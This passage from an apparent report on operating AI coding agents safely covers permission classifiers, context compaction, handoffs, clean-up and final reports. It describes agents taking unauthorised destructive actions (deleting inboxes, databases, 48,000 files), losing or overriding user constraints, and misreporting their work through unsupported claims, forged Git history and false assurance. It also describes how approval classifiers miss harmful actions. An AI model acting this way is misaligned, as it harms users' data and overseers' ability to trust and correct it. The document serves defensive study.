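Soldani reports that since Claude Code 2.1.283, new terminal sessions on every plan start in the classifier-based auto mode by default. In Anthropic's original description, file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it. The classifier's quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and its second stage reasons about the flagged actions.

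The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, since these might bias it towards approval. It doesn't receive tool results either, which protects it from prompt injection.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

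In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. That comparison is weaker evidence because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and because users chose their own mode.

Independent results for unclear requests are much worse. Yang and colleagues found that the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor the tool results contained the rule that the action broke. For example, the benchmark might let the agent delete only the user's own files, although the user had never said so.

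The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before | After | Authorised actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the first results because the checkers judged the actions again. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy administrator's might not be.

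A classifier that doesn't see tool results can miss out-of-scope actions. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the command doesn't show who owns the job. In a common test procedure with nine models, the classifiers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations even when they had the rules. Adding the tool results reduced that to 4%, although it would also expose the classifier to any instructions planted in them.

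The Codex checker had a different weakness. It rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with scope statements, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small. Reversibility is a good reason to require less approval for actions within the scope the user authorised, but an out-of-scope action is still unauthorised even if it can be reversed.

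Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A sensible division is to let a classifier handle routine work and have people review the few actions that could do serious damage. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's earlier sample, a person would review about eight of every thousand calls.

### Requirements before the commit point

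The evidence supports four requirements for a destructive action: naming the target, previewing the effect, testing the recovery procedure, and basing approval on how reversible the action is and how much it could affect.

The request should identify the target by something only one object can match, such as the database's unique identifier. If the agent worked out the target itself, it should ask the user to confirm it.

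The preview should list everything the command would change, and the system that will carry out the command should generate it, rather than relying on the agent's description. At PocketOS, a preview listing a production volume and its backups would have shown that the command's target and scope were wrong. Approval should cover only the action in the preview, so the agent has to ask again if it changes the command.

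A recovery counts as tested once someone has restored the data and checked it. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak describes this as putting the recovery path outside the failure domain, the part of the system that a single failure can destroy.

A simple model shows why recovery matters so much. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is wrong, $c$ the probability that an approver catches the error, $n$ the number of records at stake and $\rho$ the share that the company can restore. The expected number of records lost is

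$$E[L] = p\,(1 - c)\,n\,(1 - \rho)$$

Suppose a deletion would destroy a million records and has a 2% chance of being wrong. With no backup and an approver as inattentive as the paid testers ($c = 0.136$), the expected loss is 17,280 records. With no approver but a backup that restores 95% of the data, the expected loss is 1,000 records. The inputs other than $c$ are invented, and someone reviewing a single important deletion would probably do better than the testers.

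For the staging database, the work could go in this order:

| Step | How the company could undo it | Who could notice a mistake | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block connections to the old database | Allow connections again | Teams whose programs still use it | Administrator, with notice to those teams |
| Copy it to separate storage and restore the copy on a spare server | Delete the copy | Nobody outside the task | None beyond the original request |
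| Wait a week, then delete the original | Restore the tested copy | Teams that need it before the restore finishes | Administrator, after seeing the identifier and preview |
| Delete the copy after the agreed retention period | Impossible | Anyone who still needs the old data | Administrator and the data's owner |

If the agent blocks connections to the database before copying it, nobody can add data that the copy would miss. Blocking connections also reveals any forgotten program that still uses the database, while the problem is still easy to fix. The login used for the deletion should work only on this database, expire soon after the administrator approves, and give no access to the copy.

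Just before the deletion, the harness should compare the database's identifier with the approved one and check the connection log again for attempts during the week. If the identifier differs or a program has tried to connect, the harness should withdraw the login and the agent should go back to exploring.

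## Handing work to another agent or a person

Once the old staging database is gone, the first agent asks a second agent to remove its address from the company's configuration files. The second agent did not see the inspection, the administrator's instructions or the week of connection logs, so it knows only what the first agent passes on and what it can find out itself.

The same problem arises without a second agent. After compaction, an agent works from a summary of its own history. When it resumes a task in a later session, for example after the week's wait before the deletion, it works from whatever notes the earlier session left. In both cases, and when a person takes over, the recipient needs the state of the task, the constraints, the authority to act and the unresolved problems.

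| Handoff | Task state | Constraints | Authority | Unresolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the same agent after compaction, during the inspection | Which logs it has read | "Ask me before you delete anything" | Still read-only | A quarterly job may need the database |
| To a later session, after the week's wait | Connections are off, and the restored copy works | Delete only the database with the approved identifier | Needs a new login | A program tried to connect on Thursday |
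| To another agent, after the deletion | The database is gone, but files still contain its address | Change only that address | May edit those entries and nothing else | The billing team has not confirmed its new address |
| To a person, at any point | What has changed and what is still running | Which limits still apply | Which logins the agent still holds | What the person has to decide, and by when |

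A recipient can often work out the state of a task by reading files and logs, but these won't contain instructions that were given only in the conversation.

### Constraints that disappear in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes a screenshot in which the agent runs deletion commands while she tries to stop it. She could not do so from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

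The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. Her account is good evidence that the agent acted without confirmation, but weaker evidence of why, because she diagnosed the cause herself.

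In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30.

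The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was lost (37%). In a separate test, the user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping the instruction in the context helps, but it doesn't reliably prevent deletions.

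Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 constraints of their own into long records of chats, tool use and research. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. Most of the methods used small or open-weight models, and many of the records were several separate conversations joined together, so the average may understate what a current agent would keep on a single task. Results also varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints depending on the setting.

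*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not derive the new program from the original or wrap the original. The compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two.

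Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they probably also wrote most of the later summaries, which may explain part of the rise in omissions over time.

In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or touch. An agent needs to know what it is building to continue, and can often recover that from its files, but it can keep working without knowing about a prohibition.

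Agents also break rules they still have. In the rebuilding test, cheating began before the first compaction, so a lost rule could not have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could instead cause its loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to include it in the summary.

### What a missing constraint does

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, measured the effect of losing a constraint rather than how often it happens. Their simulated test environment, FORGE-Bench, varies three factors:

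- **Goal pressure:** the agent faces something like a deadline or a storage limit.
- **Constraint degradation:** a summary keeps the agent's progress but omits what it must not do.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** the agent is able to take an action that it has no permission to take.

The researchers collected 1,800 runs from five models in 16 kinds of work. A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something outside the agent. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. In the 1,200 runs that tested every combination of the factors, the rates of lost control were:

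| Constraints in the context | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0% | 9.33% |
| Omitted | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow from the definition, since an agent can't take an unauthorised action that isn't available. Goal pressure mattered less than the other two factors. When the constraints were missing and an unauthorised action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

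Ying and colleagues then compared three versions of the context in four kinds of work. No agent lost control when given the full history or a compacted history that kept the constraints, but 87% lost control when the compacted history omitted them. In one task, the summary kept the goal of restoring a service and mentioned an earlier version to return to, but left out the requirement that the release owner approve the change. Agents carried out the change when they should only have prepared it.

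The researchers removed the constraints deliberately, so the 87% does not measure how often compaction causes a violation. They had also chosen the four kinds of work with the highest rates. Across all ten kinds in that part of the study, the rate was 62%. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, where compaction dropped the constraint on its own, the rate was 37%.

"Loss of control" is also a strong term for what happened, because an agent that never learned about the approval rule was not defying it. The results mainly support fixing the summary, though the 9.33% shows that a complete summary does not always prevent a violation.

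### Requirements that become suggestions

A constraint can also stay in the handoff but lose its force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this with blockers, which are unresolved conditions that forbid an action. They describe a blocker with four fields:

| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | What must not happen yet? | Do not send the summary to the vendor |
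| Prerequisite | What would lift the restriction? | Approval from a security review |
| Owner | Who can resolve it? | The security team |
| Fallback | What may the recipient do meanwhile? | Request the approval |

In each of the 1,296 episodes, a reviewer with all the information identified the blocker, a second step produced a handoff, and an executor that could not see the full policy chose an action. The reviewer was right every time. When the handoff included the blocker unchanged, the executor never took the forbidden action.

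The researchers then changed the handoff in five ways. Where they tested several versions of a change, the table shows the version that led to the most forbidden actions.

| Change to the handoff | What happens to the blocker | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership deferral | A named person's duty becomes a check that someone may do later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk outweigh the objection | 76.4% | 33.3% |
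| Compression | Several rounds of summarising remove fields | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | The blocker becomes a small adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | An earlier approval takes the place of a current one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

In one example, the handoff described the missing security approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway. A search of the handoff for "approval" would have found the word, so checking that a handoff still mentions a topic does not show that it preserves the constraint.

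These rates come from artificial tasks, under conditions the researchers designed to put the blocker under pressure, so they don't describe ordinary handoffs. The researchers also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and its caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that went ahead after reading "a formality" was following its instructions.

Sun and colleagues also tested repairs on 64 handoffs, most of which had lost the blocker's force:

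| Repair | Forbidden action | Handoffs with the blocker intact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 4.7% |
| Restore all four fields | 0% | 100% |
| Restore every field except stop status | 7.0% | 0% |
| Ask the executor to check for authorisation | 1.6% | 4.7% |

Stop status had the largest immediate effect. Agents still took no forbidden actions when any one of the other three fields was omitted from the repair. Those fields matter for the next step, because an agent that knows only that it must stop doesn't know whom to ask. The full repair also corrected the handoff's recommended action where necessary, so the 0% did not come only from adding four lines of text.

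The authorisation check worked almost as well as the full repair, but it left the damaged handoff unchanged. If the executor passes the same note to a third agent that doesn't perform the check, that agent may take the forbidden action. An overseer who looked only at the executor's safe action would not notice the problem.

### Repeated handoffs

Small losses add up when each handoff relies on the previous one. Suppose that a constraint has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, independently of the others, and that nobody restores it once it is gone. The chance that it survives five handoffs is

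$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. If the task has five such constraints, the chance that all of them survive is $0.59^5$, about 7%.

Real losses are probably not independent. A clearly worded constraint that survives the first summary is likely to survive the second, so multiplying the survival rates would overstate the loss. Losses still accumulate, though. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that each compaction works on the output of the one before and can only discard more. If someone instead copied the constraint from the original instruction each time, with the same 90% reliability, the fifth recipient would have a 90% chance of receiving it.

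Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured a similar effect for knowledge that agents work out for themselves. He built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

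The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, so the length limit alone doesn't explain the loss. To find the cause, Liu compared the average scores, out of 5, in four conditions:

- $M$: one agent remembers everything.
- $F$: each new agent receives the full record of earlier rounds.
- $C$: each new agent receives a short note, whose writer could read the full record.
- $R$: each new agent receives a short note, whose writer saw only the previous note and one round.

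The total loss then splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost the most, this gives

$$4.24 - 1.65 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

Changing the agent caused no loss, and shortening the record a single time caused a loss of 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous one caused a loss of 1.82 points, or 70% of the total. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Asking the writer to record evidence, revise the old note or list open questions made little difference.

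For the two strongest models, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 87–89% of the time, close to the hypothetical 90% above. A missing fact reappeared 14–15% of the time, presumably because the next player rediscovered it by playing. An agent can't recover a lost constraint this way, because editing files won't reveal an administrator's instruction. The games were also small and artificial, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to real work, but the lesson that each summary should come from the original record probably applies there too.

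### Taking over unfinished work

A poor handoff also makes the recipient repeat work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 software tasks and let another agent continue. The successor always received the files as they stood. In some runs it also received the first agent's full trace, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. The experiment used three successor models, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table gives the median number of actions and tool results per run, with the share of tasks solved in brackets.

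| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 (46.4%) | 49 (42.5%) | 175 (34.3%) |
| Files and full trace | 41 (52.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 73 (49.2%) |
| Files and summary | 53 (51.4%) | 33 (44.2%) | 123 (43.6%) |
| Files and structured note | 55 (50.8%) | 39 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

Information about the earlier work cut the number of steps by 20–59% and the amount of text the model had to process by 42–63%. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from notes could have been due to chance.

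KC and Budathoki did not measure safety, but repeating a step can cause harm. A successor that can't tell whether the first agent has already notified customers or issued a refund may do it again.

The structured note did no better than the free-form summary, but a harness can check whether its required fields are filled in, such as the files changed, the tests run, the remaining doubts and the risks of undoing the work. The full trace produced the best results, but it made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long as the structured note did.

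KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the handoff as historical evidence and check it, while Sun and colleagues told theirs to treat it as authoritative. Each approach suits part of a handoff. The recipient should verify factual statements such as "the tests passed" but obey a constraint until someone with the authority to lift it does so.

A record of earlier actions can also set a bad example. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short histories of harmful decisions and asked them to choose the next action. With a neutral instruction, several leading models never chose a harmful action, but some others often did. When the instruction also asked for consistency with the earlier behaviour, most models chose harmful actions in most scenarios. The same request had little effect after a harmless history.

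The models only named a choice without carrying it out, their step-by-step reasoning was switched off where possible, and the author wrote the histories himself. The study therefore can't show how often a working agent would continue somebody else's misconduct, but it is still a good reason not to write "carry on in the same way" in a handoff. If the first agent used a password it should not have used, the note should list that as a problem to report, so that the successor doesn't take it for the normal method.

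### Handing control to a person

Researchers have measured handoffs to people most closely in automated driving, where a car that reaches its limits asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the start of manual driving, and the car has to give at least that much warning.

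In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 participants in a simulator took an average of 3.12 seconds to react, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. If reaction times were normally distributed, a warning of 3.12 seconds would be too short for half the drivers, and about one in 40 would need more than 4.3 seconds. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that averages don't show these slower drivers and that collisions happen among the outliers.

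Some cars give far less warning. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. The same study gives 2.72 seconds as the average reaction time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in 0.56 seconds and 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

A driver can respond quickly without understanding the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites separate studies in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning, drove most safely with 7, and were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30. However, too much warning time can make drivers less alert, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. *Highly automated driving*, a study of collisions during takeovers, found that working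 memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, was the most important personal ability measured.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner if they had practised, if they were not holding a device, and if the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a screen. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers often take over without being asked, so the system has to be ready to hand over at any time.

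The figures in seconds don't transfer to software. A driver already knows how to drive and can see the road, while an administrator may need half an hour to work out what an agent has done to a database. But an agent can usually choose where to stop, which is an advantage over a car. If it stops before the deletion, the administrator can take a day to read the notes.

An agent that expects to need help should ask before it starts a step it can't safely leave half done, as in Anthropic's comparison with a surgeon. It should use a channel the person will notice, such as a phone call for something urgent, and begin with the decision they need to make. Asking the person to name the database and the next step is a better test of whether they are ready than having them click "accept", which shows only that they reacted.

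### Requirements for a handoff

The harness should carry constraints word for word, separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this in which a small model reads each user message and adds any constraints to a list, which the harness attaches after compaction. The list contained 90–95% of the constraints. In a two-choice test, agents followed 93–96% of them, compared with about 54%, close to guessing, when they had only the compacted history. More simply, the user could mark a constraint and the harness could copy its exact text, so that no model has to recognise it.

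Saving the full history to a file is useful but not enough. Salle and colleagues found that it did not improve agents' scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on one benchmark. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that an agent which doesn't know what compaction removed has little reason to search for it, so the new context should at least include a note that it begins with a summary. A gate should also enforce any constraint whose violation would cause serious harm.

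A handoff must not expand anyone's authority. For example, an administrator may authorise an agent to remove one address from configuration files that the agent cannot access. The second agent it asks for help can probably edit every file the company has. The harness should check each edit against what the administrator authorised, rather than what either agent can access. Otherwise, an agent could get around its restrictions by asking a more powerful one. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a mathematical method for deciding how much authority to delegate as risks change, but has not yet tested it.

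The recipient should confirm receipt before the sender gives up responsibility, much as a robot keeps its grip on a tool until a person has taken the weight. If the recipient is an agent, it can send back the address it will remove, the constraints and the open blockers, and the harness can compare them with the originals. A match shows that the information arrived, but not that the agent will act on it. Digital signatures, covered later, can show who sent the handoff and whether anyone altered it.

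No irreversible action should be pending when an agent hands off its work. If the agent has scheduled a deletion for midnight, it should either cancel the deletion or remain responsible until the deletion is complete, because a recipient who discovers the schedule at one in the morning can't undo it.

For the staging task, the handoff to the second agent might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
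| Task state | The first agent deleted the old database on Tuesday at 10:00; the deletion log is attached |
| Constraint, in the administrator's words | "Only remove the old address. Don't restart anything." |
| Authority | Edit entries that contain the old address, until Friday |
| Blocker | Do not edit the billing program's file until the billing team confirms its new address; meanwhile, leave the entry alone and ask them |
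| Pending actions | None |
| Receipt | The second agent has returned the address, the constraint and the blocker, and all three match |

The blocker specifies that work must stop, what has to happen before it resumes, who the owner is, and what the fallback is. If the note had included only a remark that the billing team "may want to check its file", the second agent could reasonably have edited the file.

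## Clean-up, stopping and the final report

After handing over the configuration files, the first agent still has to remove what it created, decide whether its work is finished, and tell the administrator what happened. The old database is gone, as the administrator wanted, but each of these jobs can still do damage. The agent might delete the only backup along with its temporary files, go on to retire another database that looks unused, or report that every configuration file is up to date when the billing program's file still contains the old address.

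### Deleting too much

In September 2026, a developer reported losing most of a project to an agent's clean-up script. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and that 10 of 11 repair jobs had gone well. The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy on which the agent tested its repairs.

According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them and emptied the folders they led to.

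According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218 were live project files, which were gone in 103 seconds. The script also damaged the local Git history that could have restored them, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent promptly admitted that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. All these figures come from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

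SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the loss happened while a test environment was being rebuilt. The agent was cleaning up an old copy so that it could build a new one. A safeguard that applied only at the end of the task would have come too late, so clean-up rules should apply whenever an agent deletes something it regards as its own.

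Other agents have confused a user's files with temporary ones. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to change HOME, the setting that points to a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The agents had full access and no sandbox. Sottiaux does not say whether they were cleaning up at the time. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) cites a clearer case from OpenAI's documentation, in which a preview of GPT-5.6 ran destructive clean-up on virtual machines that the user had not named.

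### Working out what is obsolete

Clean-up is harder when no record shows what the system still needs. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RepoClean* with 200 tasks from 34 open-source Python projects. They took code that a project's developers had deleted, put it back into a newer version, and kept the cases where this made at least one test file fail. The agent had to find and remove the obsolete code without damaging the current program. A task counted as resolved only if every test file passed afterwards.

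The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23% of the tasks, and the worst resolved 1%. In 88% of the unresolved attempts, the agents left more than a tenth of the obsolete lines in place.

The agents also removed code that the program needed. In 113 of the tasks, some test files passed before the agent started, so new damage could be detected. The seven models made 791 attempts at these tasks, and in 115 of them (15%) at least one of those files failed afterwards. In 72 of the 115, the agent had also repaired a file that had been failing, so someone who checked only the repairs would have seen progress.

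An agent's own tests may not reveal such damage. In one task, Kimi K3 deleted a method (a named piece of code that other code can call) that the program still used. The agent then wrote a test to check that the method was gone, which passed, but an existing test that called the method failed.

Bayes' rule shows why the agent's test was worthless as evidence:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})\Pr(\text{right}) + \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})\Pr(\text{wrong})}$$

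Suppose that 85% of an agent's deletions are right. A test that only checks whether the code is gone passes after every deletion, so a pass leaves the probability that the deletion was right at 85%. Suppose instead that a test of the rest of the program passes after 95% of right deletions and 30% of wrong ones. A pass then raises the probability to about 95%. A test is informative only if it is more likely to fail after a wrong deletion than after a right one. Tests written before the deletion also have the advantage that the agent's mistaken belief could not have shaped them.

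The researchers planted the old code in RepoClean, so it does not measure how well agents remove their own leftovers. That task is easier for an agent that keeps a list of what it creates. The results are a reason to keep such a list, since agents are evidently poor at inferring what is safe to delete. Even when told which files contained obsolete code, only one of three models clearly improved. On a subset of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, while the number of tasks completed by each of the other two models changed by one.

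### Leaving too much behind

The opposite failure is leaving behind things that somebody has to pay for or protect. Yuan and colleagues asked three models to repair a program, and the share of obsolete code the models removed was 28 to 37 percentage points lower when the request didn't mention clean-up. The models still repaired about as many tests, so the leftovers would have been easy to miss.

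In *Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees*, the developer Owain.Codes (2026) describes a case close to the staging task. One of the developer's scripts gave each Claude Code session its own copy of a website's database, and another deleted the copy when Claude Code removed the session's working folder. But the developer usually finished by archiving the chat, which does not trigger the deletion script. A fallback script searched for leftover copies by name, but it missed every copy made before the developer renamed the main database. A reader who had adopted the scripts discovered the problem after finding copies filling up a server. If the original database held customer records, each forgotten copy would have held them too.

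The $2,400 cloud bill described earlier is a more expensive example. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the agent created a database costing $375 a month, along with unnecessary duplicates of other services and storage accounts. The whole environment should have cost about $30. Over six months, the database alone would have cost $2,250, nearly the entire bill.

That mistake happened during set-up, and deleting everything at the end would also have been wrong, because the developer wanted a database. But a final report listing each running service with its monthly price would probably have exposed the error. If the developer had noticed after a week, the database would have cost about $87.

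Forgotten access can be worse than forgotten storage because a later agent may use it. If the PocketOS token had expired once Crane finished the domain work, the agent could not have used it to delete anything.

### Stopping too early or too late

An agent can stop too early and leave work unfinished, or stop too late and keep acting with access it no longer needs. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how often users complain about each problem. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for delegation failures, cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

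Agents stopped before finishing in 4.5% of these failures and ran on without making progress in 15.4%. One user described an agent that was stuck in a loop and tried to stop itself 294 times. The percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks. They may not show which failures are most common, because the ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with what participants in the researchers' survey had experienced.

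Continuing after the task is complete is also different from running on without progress. Mittal and colleagues have no separate category for it. Their closest category is work outside the scope of the task, at 7.5%, but that can happen at any point in a run.

In RepoClean, GPT-6 Astra submitted its work as finished in all 154 tasks it failed to resolve, while Qwen3.8-27B ran out of time in 76% of its 181 failures. The agents could not see the final tests, so GPT-6 Astra may have had no sign that anything was wrong. These results suggest that an agent's decision to stop is weak evidence that the task is done.

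A simple rule describes when another step is worth taking. Let $g$ be the expected benefit of the step to the task, $c$ its cost, $h$ the probability that it does damage and $D$ the size of that damage. The agent should continue only if

$$g > c + hD$$

Once the task is complete, $g$ is zero, so even a small risk is too much. An agent can always find something else to improve unless somebody has defined "complete". For the staging task, the administrator could define the task as complete when the old database is gone, no file outside billing contains its address, and the billing entry has a named owner. If the agent notices another unused database, it should leave that database alone and mention it in the report.

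### Giving the agent permission to quit

Sometimes an agent should stop because it cannot continue safely. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether telling agents they could quit made them safer. They gave 12 models from 2024 and 2025 the same 144 tasks, in which the user's request was harmless but left out something important. A language model simulated the tools, and the researchers compared three versions of the instructions:

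- **Baseline:** the instructions do not mention quitting.
- **Simple option:** the agent may quit whenever it wants to.
- **Explicit rules:** the agent must quit if it cannot rule out harm or lacks the information to act safely, but not if it can take a safe action or safely find out more.

In one example, the user wanted to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. The baseline agent used the first. The agent with the simple option noticed the ambiguity but sent the Bitcoin anyway. The agent with explicit rules stopped and asked which address was right.

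A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the baseline with the explicit rules for four of the models.

| Model | Tasks the agent quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

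Across all 12 models, explicit rules raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Giving agents the option to quit without these rules raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that the option alone does not overcome.

The average understates the loss of helpfulness for the models that responded most. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the six proprietary models and rose by 0.04 for the six open ones, most of which rarely quit. Safety rose by 0.64 for the proprietary models, so the trade-off still looks good.

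Quitting might look worse in ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to go wrong, and most agents scored only about 1 for helpfulness even without the option to quit, so quitting could not lower their scores much. An unnecessary stop wastes more when the request is clear. The safety score also measured the risk of the agent's actions, so an agent that quit halfway would not necessarily lose points for the state it left behind. An agent that quits during a real task should therefore list what it has already changed and what is still running.

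### Claims, evidence and assurances

A final report can be wrong in several ways, and each needs a different check. Al Hasan and Biswas distinguish unsupported claims, which they call "deception" (86 incidents); forged evidence, which they call "fabrication" (53); and false assurance (50). Both labels describe the agent's output, not its intent.

| Problem | What the agent does | Reported example | What would expose it |
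|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Claims an action or a check without evidence that it happened | It said that it had restored a configuration file, but its changes were still there | Inspecting the file |
| Forged evidence | Invents logs, data or other records to support a claim | After causing a crash, it produced a false Git history that shifted the blame | Getting the history directly from Git |
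| False assurance | Presents flawed or untested work as safe | It called code ready for customers despite 16 serious security flaws | An independent security test |

In the configuration file case, the developer had told the agent to add new code without changing existing code. The agent changed existing code anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have undone the change and said that a comparison with the original showed no differences. Running the comparison would have shown that the files still differed.

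False assurance is harder to catch because the files are where the agent says they are, and only a proper test will show that they are unsafe. For example, telling the user that the staging database's backup is fine would be a false assurance if the backup file existed but nobody had tried to restore it.

### Reports that conceal an unauthorised action

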